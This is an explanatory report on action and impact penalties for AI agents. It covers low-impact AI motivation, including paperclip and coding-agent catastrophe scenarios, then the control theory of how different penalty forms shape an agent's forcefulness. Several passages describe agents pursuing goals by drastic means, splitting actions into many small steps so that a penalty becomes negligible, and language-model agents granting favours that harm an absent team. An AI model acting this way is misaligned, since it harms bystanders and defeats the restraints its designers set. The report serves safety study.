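# Action penalties and low-impact agents: how the cost of acting changes how forcefully an agent pursues its goals

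## What an action penalty is and what it means to act forcefully

An action penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward for its own actions, whatever their consequences. For example, a motor controller may lose points for the force it applies, and a language model may lose points for the length of its answers. Control engineers have used such penalties for decades, partly to save energy and reduce wear on machinery. AI safety researchers became interested in them because they hoped that penalizing an agent for what it does, or for what it changes, would make it pursue its goal gently and leave the rest of the world alone. How well this works depends a good deal on what is penalized and on what the agent stands to gain by acting despite the penalty.

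An agent, in the abstract sense used here, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's task as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. This definition does not include moderation, so a more violent policy counts as better if it brings in even slightly more reward.

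A designer who wants moderation can subtract something from the reward. Write u for the goal and R for whatever the designer wants to keep small. The penalised objective is then

u − λR

where λ, the penalty weight, is the price of one unit of R in units of the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out this general form for AI systems, with R as a measure of the agent's impact on the world, and most later proposals keep its shape. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe the agent as weighing its goal against "how much of a mess" it makes. When R measures the difference the agent makes to the world, or to what anyone can still achieve in it, the charge is an impact penalty. The wider term is impact regulariser (the phrase appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)), and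 it covers any penalty, on actions or on consequences, that a designer adds to keep an agent's effect on the world small.

### Why anyone wanted a low-impact goal

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the goal "make paperclips". A weak AI with this goal would improve a factory. A very powerful one could take control of the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, and colonise other planets to do the same there. The naive version of the goal requires this, because every additional paperclip counts. Other goals also put no limit on the means used to achieve them. "Filter spam in this account" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient.

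Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to use unlimited means if the agent cares about being certain it has succeeded. The entry *low impact* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron. The goal is only to fill one cauldron, but an agent with no penalty for fetching buckets has a reason to fetch another if doing so makes it even slightly more confident that the cauldron is full.

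A designer could give an agent a list of prohibitions, but the list would have to grow with the agent's power. "Don't kill anyone" would need "don't imprison people" after it, and then something about happiness and liberty. Low impact was meant to spare the designer this list by penalising large changes in general, so that the AI would make a few more paperclips and otherwise do nothing disruptive. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, described this on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", because it is hard to specify what people want and might be easier to capture a heuristic about what they don't want. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, connect the aim to a puzzle of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else", which is the requirement that low-impact research addresses.

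All of this assumes an agent that really does maximise, and the early arguments were informal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version. In its model, the designer supplies a reward function over outcomes that only approximates the designer's true preferences, and the agent, which knows its environment, picks the policy that scores highest on that function. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a certain threshold. This threshold lies between the value achieved by the best policy chosen in complete ignorance and the lower value that comes from competently optimising an unrelated reward. The paper gives conditions under which a capable agent with almost any fixed outcome-based goal falls below the threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what he wants.

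Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as well as it did under human management. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get a single code change accepted, so it would need to be competent to do serious harm. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces something of value. This is encouraging for restraint in general, though limiting a capability is different from penalizing its use. The result is a theorem about a model, and they note that researchers disagree considerably about how likely such a scenario is.

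### Why the goal needs a bound and the penalty does not

Subtracting λR does not by itself stop the paperclip agent. Suppose it earns one point per paperclip without limit, and some drastic plan carries a penalty of a million points. If the plan yields two million paperclips, the agent should still carry it out. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have a maximum that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. They want no maximum on R, because if R stopped rising at some level, an agent that had reached that level could do any amount of further damage without added penalty.

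Armstrong had used a bounded goal of this sort in an earlier blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where the agent earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing after that. A commenter under the post supplied the arithmetic that makes the bound matter. Let u lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent always have the option of doing nothing, at no penalty. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, so the agent will choose another plan only if that plan also scores at least 0. Since u is at most 1, the plan's penalty λR is at most 1 too, and so

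R ≤ 1/λ.

That puts a ceiling on measured impact, but only if the goal is bounded and inaction carries no penalty. The goal u should also be easy to satisfy, because if the last hundredth of u is hard to get, the agent may use up its remaining allowance of impact pursuing it. The ceiling applies to R as the agent computes it, so it is only as reliable as the impact measure behind R.

### Size, speed and persistence

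Judging whether a penalty makes an agent less forceful requires a more exact definition of "forceful." In this report, an agent's forcefulness, or aggressiveness, means how large, fast and persistent its actions are for a given distance between the current state and the goal. Neither term implies hostility.

A heater in a room at 18 degrees, with the thermostat set to 20, can act more or less forcefully in size, speed and persistence. It may put out one kilowatt or three, and it may aim to reach 20 degrees in ten minutes or over an hour. If somebody opens a window and the temperature stops rising, one controller may shut the heater off or settle at 19 degrees, while another burns fuel all night. These comparisons must hold the distance to the goal fixed, because a heater running at full power in a freezing house is responding to a large gap, while one running at full power over half a degree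 is aggressive. For a linear feedback controller, whose action is proportional to the error, this aggressiveness is measured by the gain, which is the size of the action per unit of error.

The size, speed and persistence of an agent's actions can vary independently. In the fable, each broomstick carries an ordinary bucket at an ordinary pace, and the flood comes from the broomsticks' persistence and number. A penalty that makes each action smaller might not reduce that kind of aggressiveness.

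### Effort, consequences and departure from the normal

A penalty can apply to effort, as when a motorist pays for petrol by the litre whether or not the trip was worth making. It can apply to consequences, as when a tenant who damages the flat loses part of the deposit, regardless of how much effort went into the damage. It can also apply to departure from a normal way of acting, as when a restaurant chain marks a cook down for straying from the recipe even if the dish comes out better.

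All of these have counterparts in AI. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes a penalty on effort. During training, the model attempts the same problem several times. When enough attempts succeed, the developers set a reference length from the successful ones and deduct reward from those that run longer, up to a fixed maximum. They report that this curbed the growth in generated text and improved generalisation. The deduction depends on how much the model wrote, not on what the extra text would do to anyone.

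Krakovna's standard example for impact penalties is an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Breaking the vase is a side effect, which she defines as an impact unnecessary for the objective, because the agent could have walked around it. An impact penalty penalizes the agent for breaking the vase. An action penalty could easily make things worse, because the straight path through the vase is shorter, and an agent penalized for each step has one more reason to take it. This is the clearest case for distinguishing the two penalties, since discouraging movement can lead to more damage.

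A penalty on departure depends on how far the agent's behavior is from a reference policy, which the designer regards as normal or safe. If that policy avoids vases, staying close to it protects them, even though the penalty doesn't measure damage. The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to copy any carelessness in the reference policy.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that judge outcomes from objectives that judge actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Penalties on effort and on departure belong to the second group, and the designer can compute them without predicting how an action will affect the world. An impact penalty requires that prediction, as well as a baseline describing how the world would otherwise have gone. But it directly penalizes the effects on the world that people were worried about.

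### The one-step case

The effect of an action penalty is easiest to see when the agent acts once. Let the agent start at 0, let the target be g, and let an action of size a move the agent by a. The agent pays for the distance left over and for the size of its action, both squared:

cost = (g − a)² + λa²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2(g − a) + 2λa = 0, and hence

a = g/(1 + λ).

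The fraction 1/(1 + λ) is the gain, and it falls steadily as the penalty weight rises.

| λ | Best action, g = 10 | Distance left | Best action, g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The penalty reduces the action, as its advocates hope. With the target at 10, a weight of 9 cuts the action to a tenth of what it would be without the penalty, but this also leaves nine tenths of the job undone. The penalty keeps the action proportional to the gap, however, and doesn't limit its size. The last column shows that with the target at 100 and the same weight, the agent takes an action of size 10, as large as the one an agent with no penalty takes when the target is 10.

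A target at least gives the agent somewhere to stop. Many goals have no such point, and more is always better. Let each unit of action bring a benefit b, and let the agent maximise

ba − (λ/2)a².

The derivative is b − λa, so the best action is a = b/λ. Doubling the reward doubles the action. Only the ratio of b to λ matters, so a penalty weight of 100 may be severe in one system and negligible in another whose rewards run into the millions. If the benefit stops at a thousand paperclips, as in Armstrong's example, the best action is b/λ or a thousand, whichever is smaller, so the goal limits the action even when the penalty is weak.

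A penalty therefore determines how much of the penalized thing an agent will accept for a given gain toward its goal, but it doesn't cap the total. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of neural network training in general, where developers often try to enforce a firm requirement by adding a weighted penalty to the training objective. A penalty coefficient, they write, "has no meaning on its own". It fixes a trade-off, and the level of compliance is a by-product. A developer who wants a language model to give no unsafe answers may get one that gives a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade-off nobody chose. They recommend stating the required level as a constraint when the requirement is non-negotiable, and they accept penalties for softer preferences.

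*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with the sort of partial result one would expect from an exchange rate. Language-model agents could grant favours that harmed an absent team. When the researchers penalised the harmful favours, the rate of harm among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours that the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. These agents are not exact optimisers, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't test it.

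For an exact optimiser, a higher weight does guarantee something. Let plan A be best at a lower weight λ₁ and plan B at a higher weight λ₂. A scores at least as well as B at the first weight, and B at least as well as A at the second. Add the two inequalities and the goal terms cancel, which leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(R_A − R_B) ≥ 0.

Plan B's R is therefore no higher than plan A's. Raising the weight never increases R, the penalized quantity, whatever the goal or penalty, but it may increase other quantities.

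People do not always behave this way. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* reports a field study of day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late after the fine was introduced, and their number did not fall when the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that a penalty can change what people believe about their situation as well as what an act costs them. The derivation above assumes that adding a penalty leaves the goal unchanged. For a system that learns its behaviour in training, that assumption needs to be tested by experiment.

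## How the form of the penalty changes behaviour

In the one-step case, the agent did a fixed fraction of the job because the penalty was proportional to the square of its action. A designer could instead make the penalty proportional to the action's size (an absolute-value penalty), apply the same penalty to every action (a fixed penalty per action), or use no penalty and forbid actions above a certain size. With the same goal and the same weight, one of these designs can produce an agent that acts gently nearly all the time, while another can produce an agent that does nothing until it acts with full force.

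### Reducing a long plan to a single moment

An agent that acts over a stretch of time has a harder problem than an agent that acts once, because each action affects everything that comes later. The standard tool for this is the maximum principle, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. Let x be the state of the system, such as the temperature of a room, and let it change at the rate

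dx/dt = f(x) + Ba.

Here f(x) is the drift without the agent, a is the action, and B is the push that one unit of action adds. The drift can be arbitrarily complicated, but the dynamics are linear in the action, so doubling the action doubles the push. The agent receives a reward r(x) that depends on the state and a penalty λc(a) for acting. Its action can't be larger than 1 in either direction.

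The later effects of an action enter through a number called the costate, written p. It is the amount by which the total future reward would rise if something nudged the state up by one unit now. In a cold room an extra degree is worth a good deal, so p is large, and it shrinks as the room approaches the right temperature. With p in hand, the agent can score an action by a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

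H = r(x) − λc(a) + p(f(x) + Ba).

This is the net reward of the present instant plus the value of the change now under way in the state. The maximum principle says that in an optimal plan the agent takes, at every instant, the action that makes H as large as possible. Since r(x) and pf(x) don't contain a, the agent only needs to maximise

ba − λc(a), where b = pB.

This has the same form as the one-step problem in which each unit of action brought a benefit b, except that the benefit is now the value of everything that follows from one more unit of push. We can call this value "the stake". The stake depends on the penalty, because a heavier penalty changes the whole plan and p with it. The principle is only a necessary condition, so a plan can satisfy it without being the best one.

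### The best action under each form

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) work through this maximisation to explain why learned controllers so often choose the most extreme actions available. Without a penalty, only ba is left, which is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end of the allowed range. The agent therefore pushes with full force, in one direction when b is positive and in the other when b is negative. This is called bang-bang control. A hard limit on the size of actions, with no added penalty, produces the same behaviour. No action exceeds the limit, but the agent uses the whole allowance whether the stake is trivial or enormous.

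Under an absolute-value penalty, the agent maximises ba − λ|a|, which produces what control theorists call bang-off-bang behaviour. If b is above λ, each unit of action adds more benefit than penalty, so the agent acts as strongly as it can. If b is between −λ and λ, the penalty outweighs the benefit of acting in either direction, so the agent does nothing. If b is below −λ, the agent acts as strongly as it can in the opposite direction.

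A fixed cost leads to the same pattern for a different reason. Once the agent acts at all, it incurs the full penalty λ, and extra force adds nothing to it, so the agent either does nothing or uses full force. *Characterization of maximum hands-off control* (Chatterjee, Nagahara and colleagues, 2016) derives this rule for the continuous-time version, which penalises the time the agent spends acting. With a force limit of 1, full force gains |b| − λ, so the threshold is again λ. With a limit of M, full force gains M|b| − λ, so the agent acts whenever the stake exceeds λ/M, while the threshold under an absolute-value penalty stays at λ. Under a fixed cost, an agent that becomes ten times as strong will therefore act on stakes a tenth as large.

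The quadratic penalty is the only one of the four that gives a graded response. As in the one-step problem, the best action is proportional to b, and with a charge of λa² it is

a = b/(2λ),

until the limit cuts it off at |b| = 2λ. The table sets both λ and the limit to 1.

| Stake b | Hard limit only | Absolute-value penalty | Fixed cost | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
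| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between stakes of 0.9 and 1.1, the quadratic agent hardly changes what it does, while the absolute-value agent goes from complete inactivity to full force. At stakes of 2 and above, the columns are identical because none of the penalties affects the size of the action and only the hard limit restricts it.

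### The margin at zero

The top row of the table shows a less obvious difference. Under a quadratic penalty, the marginal penalty for action is 2λa, which is zero when a is zero. A small first action therefore adds very little penalty; one of size 0.01 adds only λ/10,000. Any stake, however small, is enough to justify some action, and multiplying λ by a thousand makes the actions a thousand times smaller but doesn't stop the agent from acting. An absolute-value penalty adds the same amount for each unit of action, including the first, so the agent does nothing when the stakes are low enough.

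So a designer who mainly wants the agent to leave small matters alone needs a charge that rises sharply from zero. One who mainly wants to restrain large actions needs a charge that grows faster and faster with size. Adding the two is possible. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, study the combined charge λ|a| + (θ/2)a², where θ is the weight on the quadratic part. The agent does nothing while the stake is below λ, and above that its action is

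a = (b − λ)/θ,

again up to the limit, with the mirror image for negative stakes. If both weights are 1, a stake of 0.9 brings no action, 1.1 brings 0.1, and 1.5 brings 0.5. They propose it for machinery that can't jump from nothing to full force, and they prove that the resulting action changes continuously over time. A higher λ gives more idleness and a higher θ gives smoother action, and in general a designer can't have the most of both.

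### Where the all-or-nothing rule fails

The rules don't determine the action when the stake b is exactly at a threshold. This happens when b = 0 and action carries no penalty, or when b = λ under an absolute-value penalty. One more unit of action then adds as much benefit as penalty, so a range of actions gives the same H. This makes no difference if it lasts only an instant. If it lasts longer, control theorists call that period a singular arc, and the principle as stated no longer determines the action.

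Once a heater with free fuel has brought the room to exactly the right temperature, more heat is worth nothing, so b = 0, and the best setting is the intermediate output that holds the temperature there. A heater with only "off" and "full" settings would have to switch between them faster and faster to do the same, which Seyde and colleagues call chattering. They also write that singular arcs can't arise in a linear system whose rules don't change over time, provided it is controllable, meaning that its inputs can bring it from any state to any other. That claim seems too broad. It is right for the classic single-input problem of reaching a target in the least time, but not for the heater, because the heater's reward depends on the temperature.

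Digital controllers act in steps, which adds a different complication. The straight line ba assumes an instant so short that the action barely changes the state. Over a whole step, additional action helps less as the agent nears its target. An agent that is 0.3 from its target, and whose full action would move it a distance of 1, should take an action of 0.3 even if action carries no penalty.

The one-step problem shows how much of the rule survives. If the agent pays (g − a)² for the distance left and λ|a| for its action, setting the derivative to zero gives

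a = g − λ/2,

or no action when g is below λ/2. The range of inaction is still there, but above it the agent takes a fixed amount off its action instead of jumping to the limit. With a weight of 9, it takes an action of 5.5 toward a target at 10 and an action of 95.5 toward a target at 100. The quadratic penalty with the same weight cut these to 1 and 10. An absolute-value penalty can therefore stop an agent from bothering with small gaps and hardly restrain it over large ones. With a fixed cost of 9, the agent goes the whole way whenever g is more than 3.

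Seyde and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum principle doesn't carry over directly to discrete time. The discrete-time version requires a set of permitted actions without gaps, but a controller that can only choose between two extremes has no actions in between. They judge that the controllers in their simulations act often enough, at 40 to 100 decisions a second, for the continuous-time theory to be a good approximation.

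### Many small actions or a few large ones

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is easy to calculate under every form. An agent has to move from position 3 to position 0 in 5 units of time. Its action is its speed, which can't exceed 1. It can move at full speed for 3 units and rest for 2, or move at a steady 0.6 for all 5.

| Plan | Quadratic | Absolute-value | Charge on time spent acting |
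|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed for 3 units, then rest | 3λ | 3λ | 3λ |
| Speed 0.6 for 5 units | 1.8λ | 3λ | 5λ |

The quadratic penalty favours slow, continuous effort, while a penalty on time spent acting favours bursts at full speed. The absolute-value penalty favours neither, because the stake equals λ throughout and the whole plan is a singular arc. Under the time penalty, the agent can still spend its 3 time units at full speed anywhere in the 5 available, in one burst or in hundreds, and incur the same total penalty.

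Here the quadratic penalty lowers the size of the action while lengthening the time for which the agent acts. The effect grows with the length of the job. Suppose an agent needs a total push A and divides it into N equal steps of A/N. The quadratic charge is

N × λ(A/N)² = λA²/N.

The absolute-value charge is λA however the agent divides the push, and a fixed cost comes to Nλ. With A = 100 and λ = 1:

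| Number of steps | Quadratic | Absolute-value | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A quadratic penalty on each action favours many small steps over one large one. If an agent splits an action into ten thousand equal steps with the same total effect, its total penalty is ten thousand times smaller. The broomsticks in the Sorcerer's Apprentice would therefore incur very little penalty, because they carry the water one bucket at a time. A fixed penalty per action instead favours a single huge action. A hard limit of M on the size of each action means the agent needs at least A/M steps to achieve a total effect of A, but it doesn't limit how large A can be.

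Delay limits how many steps the agent splits its action into. If each step reduces the agent's reward by d because of the lost time, the agent minimizes λA²/N + dN, which gives N = A√(λ/d) and an action penalty of A√(λd). With A = 100 and both λ and d equal to 1, it takes 100 steps and incurs a penalty of 100. If the agent is far more patient, with d = 0.0001, it takes 10,000 steps and incurs a penalty of 1. So a quadratic penalty can become negligible over a long campaign if the agent is patient enough.

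The number of steps may also depend on an incidental engineering choice, such as how often the controller runs. Suppose a motor exerts a constant force for ten seconds, and the designer sets a penalty of λ times the squared force at every control step. Moving from 50 steps a second to 100 doubles the total penalty for the same physical movement. If the penalty were instead on the squared distance moved in each step, the same change would halve the total. Multiplying the squared force by the length of the step removes the problem, and so does penalising time spent acting instead of each step.

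Measuring force in kilonewtons instead of newtons divides a quadratic penalty by a million and an absolute-value penalty by a thousand, but leaves a fixed penalty unchanged. At equal weights, the quadratic penalty is smaller than the absolute-value penalty for actions below one unit and larger for actions above it, so the choice of unit also determines which actions the quadratic form penalises less.

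### When the least total effort is also the least time acting

Engineers sometimes care mostly about how long a system is active. A stop-start car shuts off its engine when it stands still, a train coasts, and a radio link is free while the control signal is zero. Nagahara and colleagues use the term "maximum hands-off control" for the plan that reaches its target on time while staying idle for as long as possible. This plan is hard to find because the penalty on active time jumps from zero to its full value for even the smallest action. *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (Ikeda and Nagahara, 2015) illustrates the jump with a constant action of size 1/k. As k grows, the action approaches zero, but the penalty stays equal to the full length of the plan.

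The absolute-value problem is much easier to compute, and Nagahara and colleagues prove that it often has the same solution. The proof requires the problem to be "normal", which means that the stake crosses its thresholds only at isolated instants, so there are no singular arcs. Since no action exceeds 1 in size, the total size of the actions in a plan is at most the time spent acting, and the two are equal only if every action is at full force. In a normal problem the plan with the smallest total is bang-off-bang, so its total equals its time spent acting. Any other plan has a total at least as large and must spend at least that long acting, so it cannot be idle for longer.

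The limit on size is essential here. Nagahara and colleagues point out that without it, the agent could always do the whole job in a shorter and more forceful burst, so there would be no best plan.

For linear systems, *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that an engineer can check in advance. Each input must be able to control the system by itself, and with no input the system must have no resting point except the target. If both hold, the best plan never jumps directly from full force in one direction to full force in the other. It also switches at most 2nm(1 + Tω/π) times, where n is the number of state variables, m the number of inputs, T the length of the plan and ω the system's highest natural frequency. For a mass on a spring with one motor, a frequency of 1 radian per second and a ten-second plan, the limit is 16 switches.

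Without the spring, the guarantee no longer holds. A cart on a frictionless track can stay at rest at any point. In Ikeda and Nagahara's example, the cart is 1 unit from its target, approaches at speed 1, and has to be at rest on the target after 5 units of time. It can coast for half a unit of time and then brake at full force for 1 unit, or brake at half force from the start for 2 units. The total effort is 1 in both cases, so an absolute-value penalty is the same for both plans, and the solution the researchers computed numerically wasn't sparse. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same with a faster cart. Ikeda and Nagahara prove that, in general, every plan with the least time acting still has the least total effort, but a plan with the least total effort may not have the least time acting.

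Nagahara and colleagues also state the theorem for discrete time, where the designer counts the steps with a nonzero action. This version covers far fewer cases than it appears to. In a normal problem, every action must be zero or full force in either direction, so with one input and N steps there are only 3ᴺ possible sequences. In a linear system that can be run backwards, each sequence reaches the target from just one starting point. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is 2.5 units away and moves at most 1 per step, because that agent needs a fractional step. It could take two full steps and a half step, or five half steps, for the same total movement.

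A designer who wants the idle plan can use a penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that half force incurs more than half the penalty of full force. Ballotta and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Ikeda that such penalties give exactly the hands-off solutions, even for the cart. Each extra unit of force adds less to the penalty than the last, so the agent concentrates its effort at the limit. A quadratic penalty makes the agent spread its effort out, because each extra unit adds more than the last. Under the absolute-value penalty, each extra unit adds the same amount, which is why it sometimes leaves the choice open.

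All these results concern a single plan with a fixed end. A controller that runs indefinitely usually plans ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Ballotta and colleagues warn that its overall behaviour may not be sparse even when every separate plan is, and they regard the general problem as open. Nagahara and colleagues offer a partial remedy for linear systems. The designer chooses the largest share of time the controller may spend acting, say a fifth. At each update the controller calculates the shortest time in which it could reach the target, then plans over a period five times as long. The fastest plan would be active for at most a fifth of that period, so the hands-off plan is too. The researchers prove that the system stays near its target if disturbances are bounded and some further conditions hold. This method sets a firm limit on persistence, which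 none of the penalties did, but the controller still uses full force whenever it acts.

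## Penalised control over time

A controller that runs indefinitely needs a rule for how hard to push at any given gap. The best rule is usually very hard to compute, but control theorists can compute it exactly for linear systems with quadratic penalties on the gap and the action, where it is called the linear-quadratic regulator. Its action is always proportional to the gap, so the constant of proportionality, called the gain, fully describes how aggressive it is. How much the action penalty lowers the gain depends largely on whether the gap would close if the agent did nothing.

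### The regulator

Let x be the gap between the current state and the target. Control theorists usually write u for the action and keep the letter a for the rate at which the gap changes by itself. In those letters the simplest system is

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where b is the push that one unit of action adds. If a is negative, the gap closes by itself, as when a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. If a is positive, the gap grows in proportion to its size, like an unpaid debt. At every moment the agent pays qx² for the gap and λu² for its action, and it minimises the total over all future time.

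Schenato, Alpago and colleagues (2016), in *Lecture 20*, solve this with ordinary calculus. Suppose the agent always takes the action u = −kx, where k is the gain, and let b = 1. The gap then shrinks at the rate k − a, and the total cost from a starting gap x₀ is

x₀²(q + λk²) / (2(k − a)).

This holds only if k is larger than a. Otherwise the gap never closes and the cost is infinite. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives a quadratic equation, and its positive root, written for any b, is

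k = (a + √(a² + b²q/λ)) / b.

The calculation assumes that the best action is proportional to the gap. To see why it is, let Sx² be the lowest total cost the agent can achieve from a gap x. One more unit of gap then adds 2Sx to the future cost, so the stake (the value of one more unit of push) is −2Sbx. Under a quadratic penalty the best action is the stake divided by 2λ, and hence

u = −(bS/λ)x.

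The action is proportional to the gap because the stake is. The number S has to balance the cost of the present instant against the change in future cost, which leads to the Riccati equation:

2aS + q − b²S²/λ = 0.

With several state variables, a, b and q become matrices A, B and Q, and the equation becomes AᵀS + SA + Q − SBBᵀS/λ = 0. The gain is the matrix BᵀS/λ. The MIT course notes *Linear Quadratic Regulator* derive this form from the costate and point out that the gain is static, so a designer can compute it just once.

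With b = q = 1, the table compares a system that settles by itself (a = −1) with one that runs away (a = +1). It also gives each agent's total squared action for a starting gap of 1.

| λ | Gain, a = −1 | Total squared action | Gain, a = +1 | Total squared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.05 | 4.07 | 11.05 | 6.07 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.06 | 2.414 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 2.005 | 2.00 |

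At a low penalty weight, the two agents behave much alike. At a weight of 100, the first barely acts, while the second still takes an action twice the size of the gap. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowers the first agent's gain by a factor of 83 and the second's by about a sixth. The difference in total squared action is 2 in every row, and no penalty weight reduces it.

Under control, the gap shrinks at the rate √(a² + b²q/λ), which is the same for a = −1 and a = +1, so an observer who saw only the gap could not tell the two agents apart. At the highest weight, both gaps halve every 0.69 units of time, even though the agent with a = −1 barely acts and the agent with a = +1 has to act constantly.

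### Expensive control

Engineers call control with a very high penalty weight "expensive control". As λ grows, the term b²q/λ vanishes and the gain approaches (a + |a|)/b, which is zero for a stable system and 2a/b for an unstable one. *FRTN10 Exercise 8. Linear-Quadratic Control*, an exercise sheet from Lund University, notes that the unstable system's gain can't approach zero as the penalty weight grows. In the one-step problem the gain always fell toward zero, because the gap stayed the same if the agent did nothing.

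A gain barely above a would be enough to shrink the gap, and with gentler action than the limit of 2a, but the action would have to continue for much longer. For example, if a debt grows at the rate a = 1 and payments are proportional to what is owed, a gain of 1 covers only the interest. A gain of 1.1 reduces the debt, but so slowly that the payments go on for a very long time.

| Gain | Total squared payments | Total payments |
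|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.05 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 6.05 | 1.1 |

Gains of 1.1 and 11 are equally wasteful when measured by squared payments. This measure is lowest at a gain of 2, where half of each payment covers the interest and half reduces the debt. The last column shows the quantity that an absolute-value penalty would measure. It keeps falling as the gain rises, so an absolute-value penalty favours the most forceful action available against a growing problem.

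A system with several variables has several patterns of motion, called modes. Each mode has a pole, a number whose real part gives the mode's rate of growth or decay and whose imaginary part, if it has one, gives the oscillation. According to *Linear Quadratic Regulator*, when control is heavily penalised, the controller moves each unstable pole to its mirror image, so that a mode growing at rate 3 instead decays at rate 3. It leaves the stable modes nearly unchanged. A heavily penalised agent controlling a system with a hundred modes, two of them unstable, would therefore direct nearly all its effort at those two. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) observes that large unstable systems often have only a few unstable modes, and proposes learning a controller for those alone.

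Middleton and Braslavsky, in *On the relationship between logarithmic sensitivity integrals and limiting optimal control problems*, state that the least control energy needed to stabilise a linear system with a single input equals the sum of its unstable poles. They define energy as half the total squared action, and they assume the system starts in the state that a unit impulse at the input would put it in from rest. In the one-variable case, that means x₀ = b. With a = b = 1 and a gain of 2, the gap is e⁻ᵗ and the action is −2e⁻ᵗ. The squared action adds up to 2, and half of that is 1, which is the pole. A system with unstable poles at 1 and 3 would need an energy of 4. Middleton and Braslavsky also prove that no stabilising linear feedback controller, even one with internal memory, can use less energy.

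This minimum doesn't depend on q, the weight the agent gives to the gap. Even if q is a millionth, an ignored debt grows until its total cost exceeds that of any finite effort, so the agent acts against it with a gain of at least 2a/b. Doing nothing becomes the best plan only if q is exactly zero. A designer therefore can't make the agent passive by raising λ or lowering q as long as the growing mode still adds to the cost.

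A deadline changes this. Prach, Tekinalp and Bernstein (2015), in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Control by Forward Propagation of the Differential Riccati Equation*, note that when an unstable system has a fixed end time, the optimal controller leaves it unstable during the last part of the interval. In the example with a = 1, a weight of 100 and no penalty for the gap left at the end, the gain falls below 1 about 3 units of time before the deadline, and the gap grows from then on. Raising the weight to 10,000 moves that point only to 5.3 units before the deadline. On a long job, the controller therefore behaves much as it would with no deadline until shortly before the end.

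### Cheap control

At the other extreme, λ approaches zero and force is barely penalised. The gain in the one-variable system then grows without limit, roughly as √(q/λ), whether or not the system is stable.

The Lund exercises include a motor-driven cart whose controller penalises squared distance from the target and squared force, with weight λ on the force. The best force is the sum of a term proportional to distance, with gain 1/√λ, and a term proportional to speed, with gain √2/λ^(1/4). Cutting λ by a factor of 10,000 makes the cart push 100 times as hard at a given distance, but it arrives only 10 times as soon. The motion has the same shape at every λ. Released from rest, the cart overshoots the target by about 4% of its starting distance, so raising λ slows the cart without reducing the overshoot. Another exercise on the same sheet compares four settings of the penalties, and only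 the one that also penalises speed avoids overshoot.

For some systems, even unlimited force can't remove the error. An aircraft that raises its nose to climb first sinks slightly, because the elevator pushes the tail down. Control theorists describe this response by an unstable zero, a positive number z that is small when the wrong-way motion is slow. Suppose a system starts at rest and must move its output from 0 to 1, so that the error at any moment is the gap between the output and 1. Middleton and Braslavsky give the least possible value of half the total squared error as the sum of 1/z over the unstable zeros.

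For a single zero, the lower bound takes three lines. A zero at z means that the output y satisfies

∫e⁻ᶻᵗ y(t) dt = 0,

so any movement toward the target has to be offset, in this weighted total, by movement away from it. Since the error is 1 − y, its own weighted total is 1/z. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

∫e(t)² dt ≥ 2/z,

and half of this is Middleton and Braslavsky's 1/z. With z = 0.5 the total squared error is at least 4, as bad as missing the target by the full distance for 4 units of time. The error does go to zero eventually, but more force can't reduce the total below that amount. As λ falls, the agent becomes more and more violent while the error barely improves, so in these systems a moderate penalty costs very little performance.

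### Discounting

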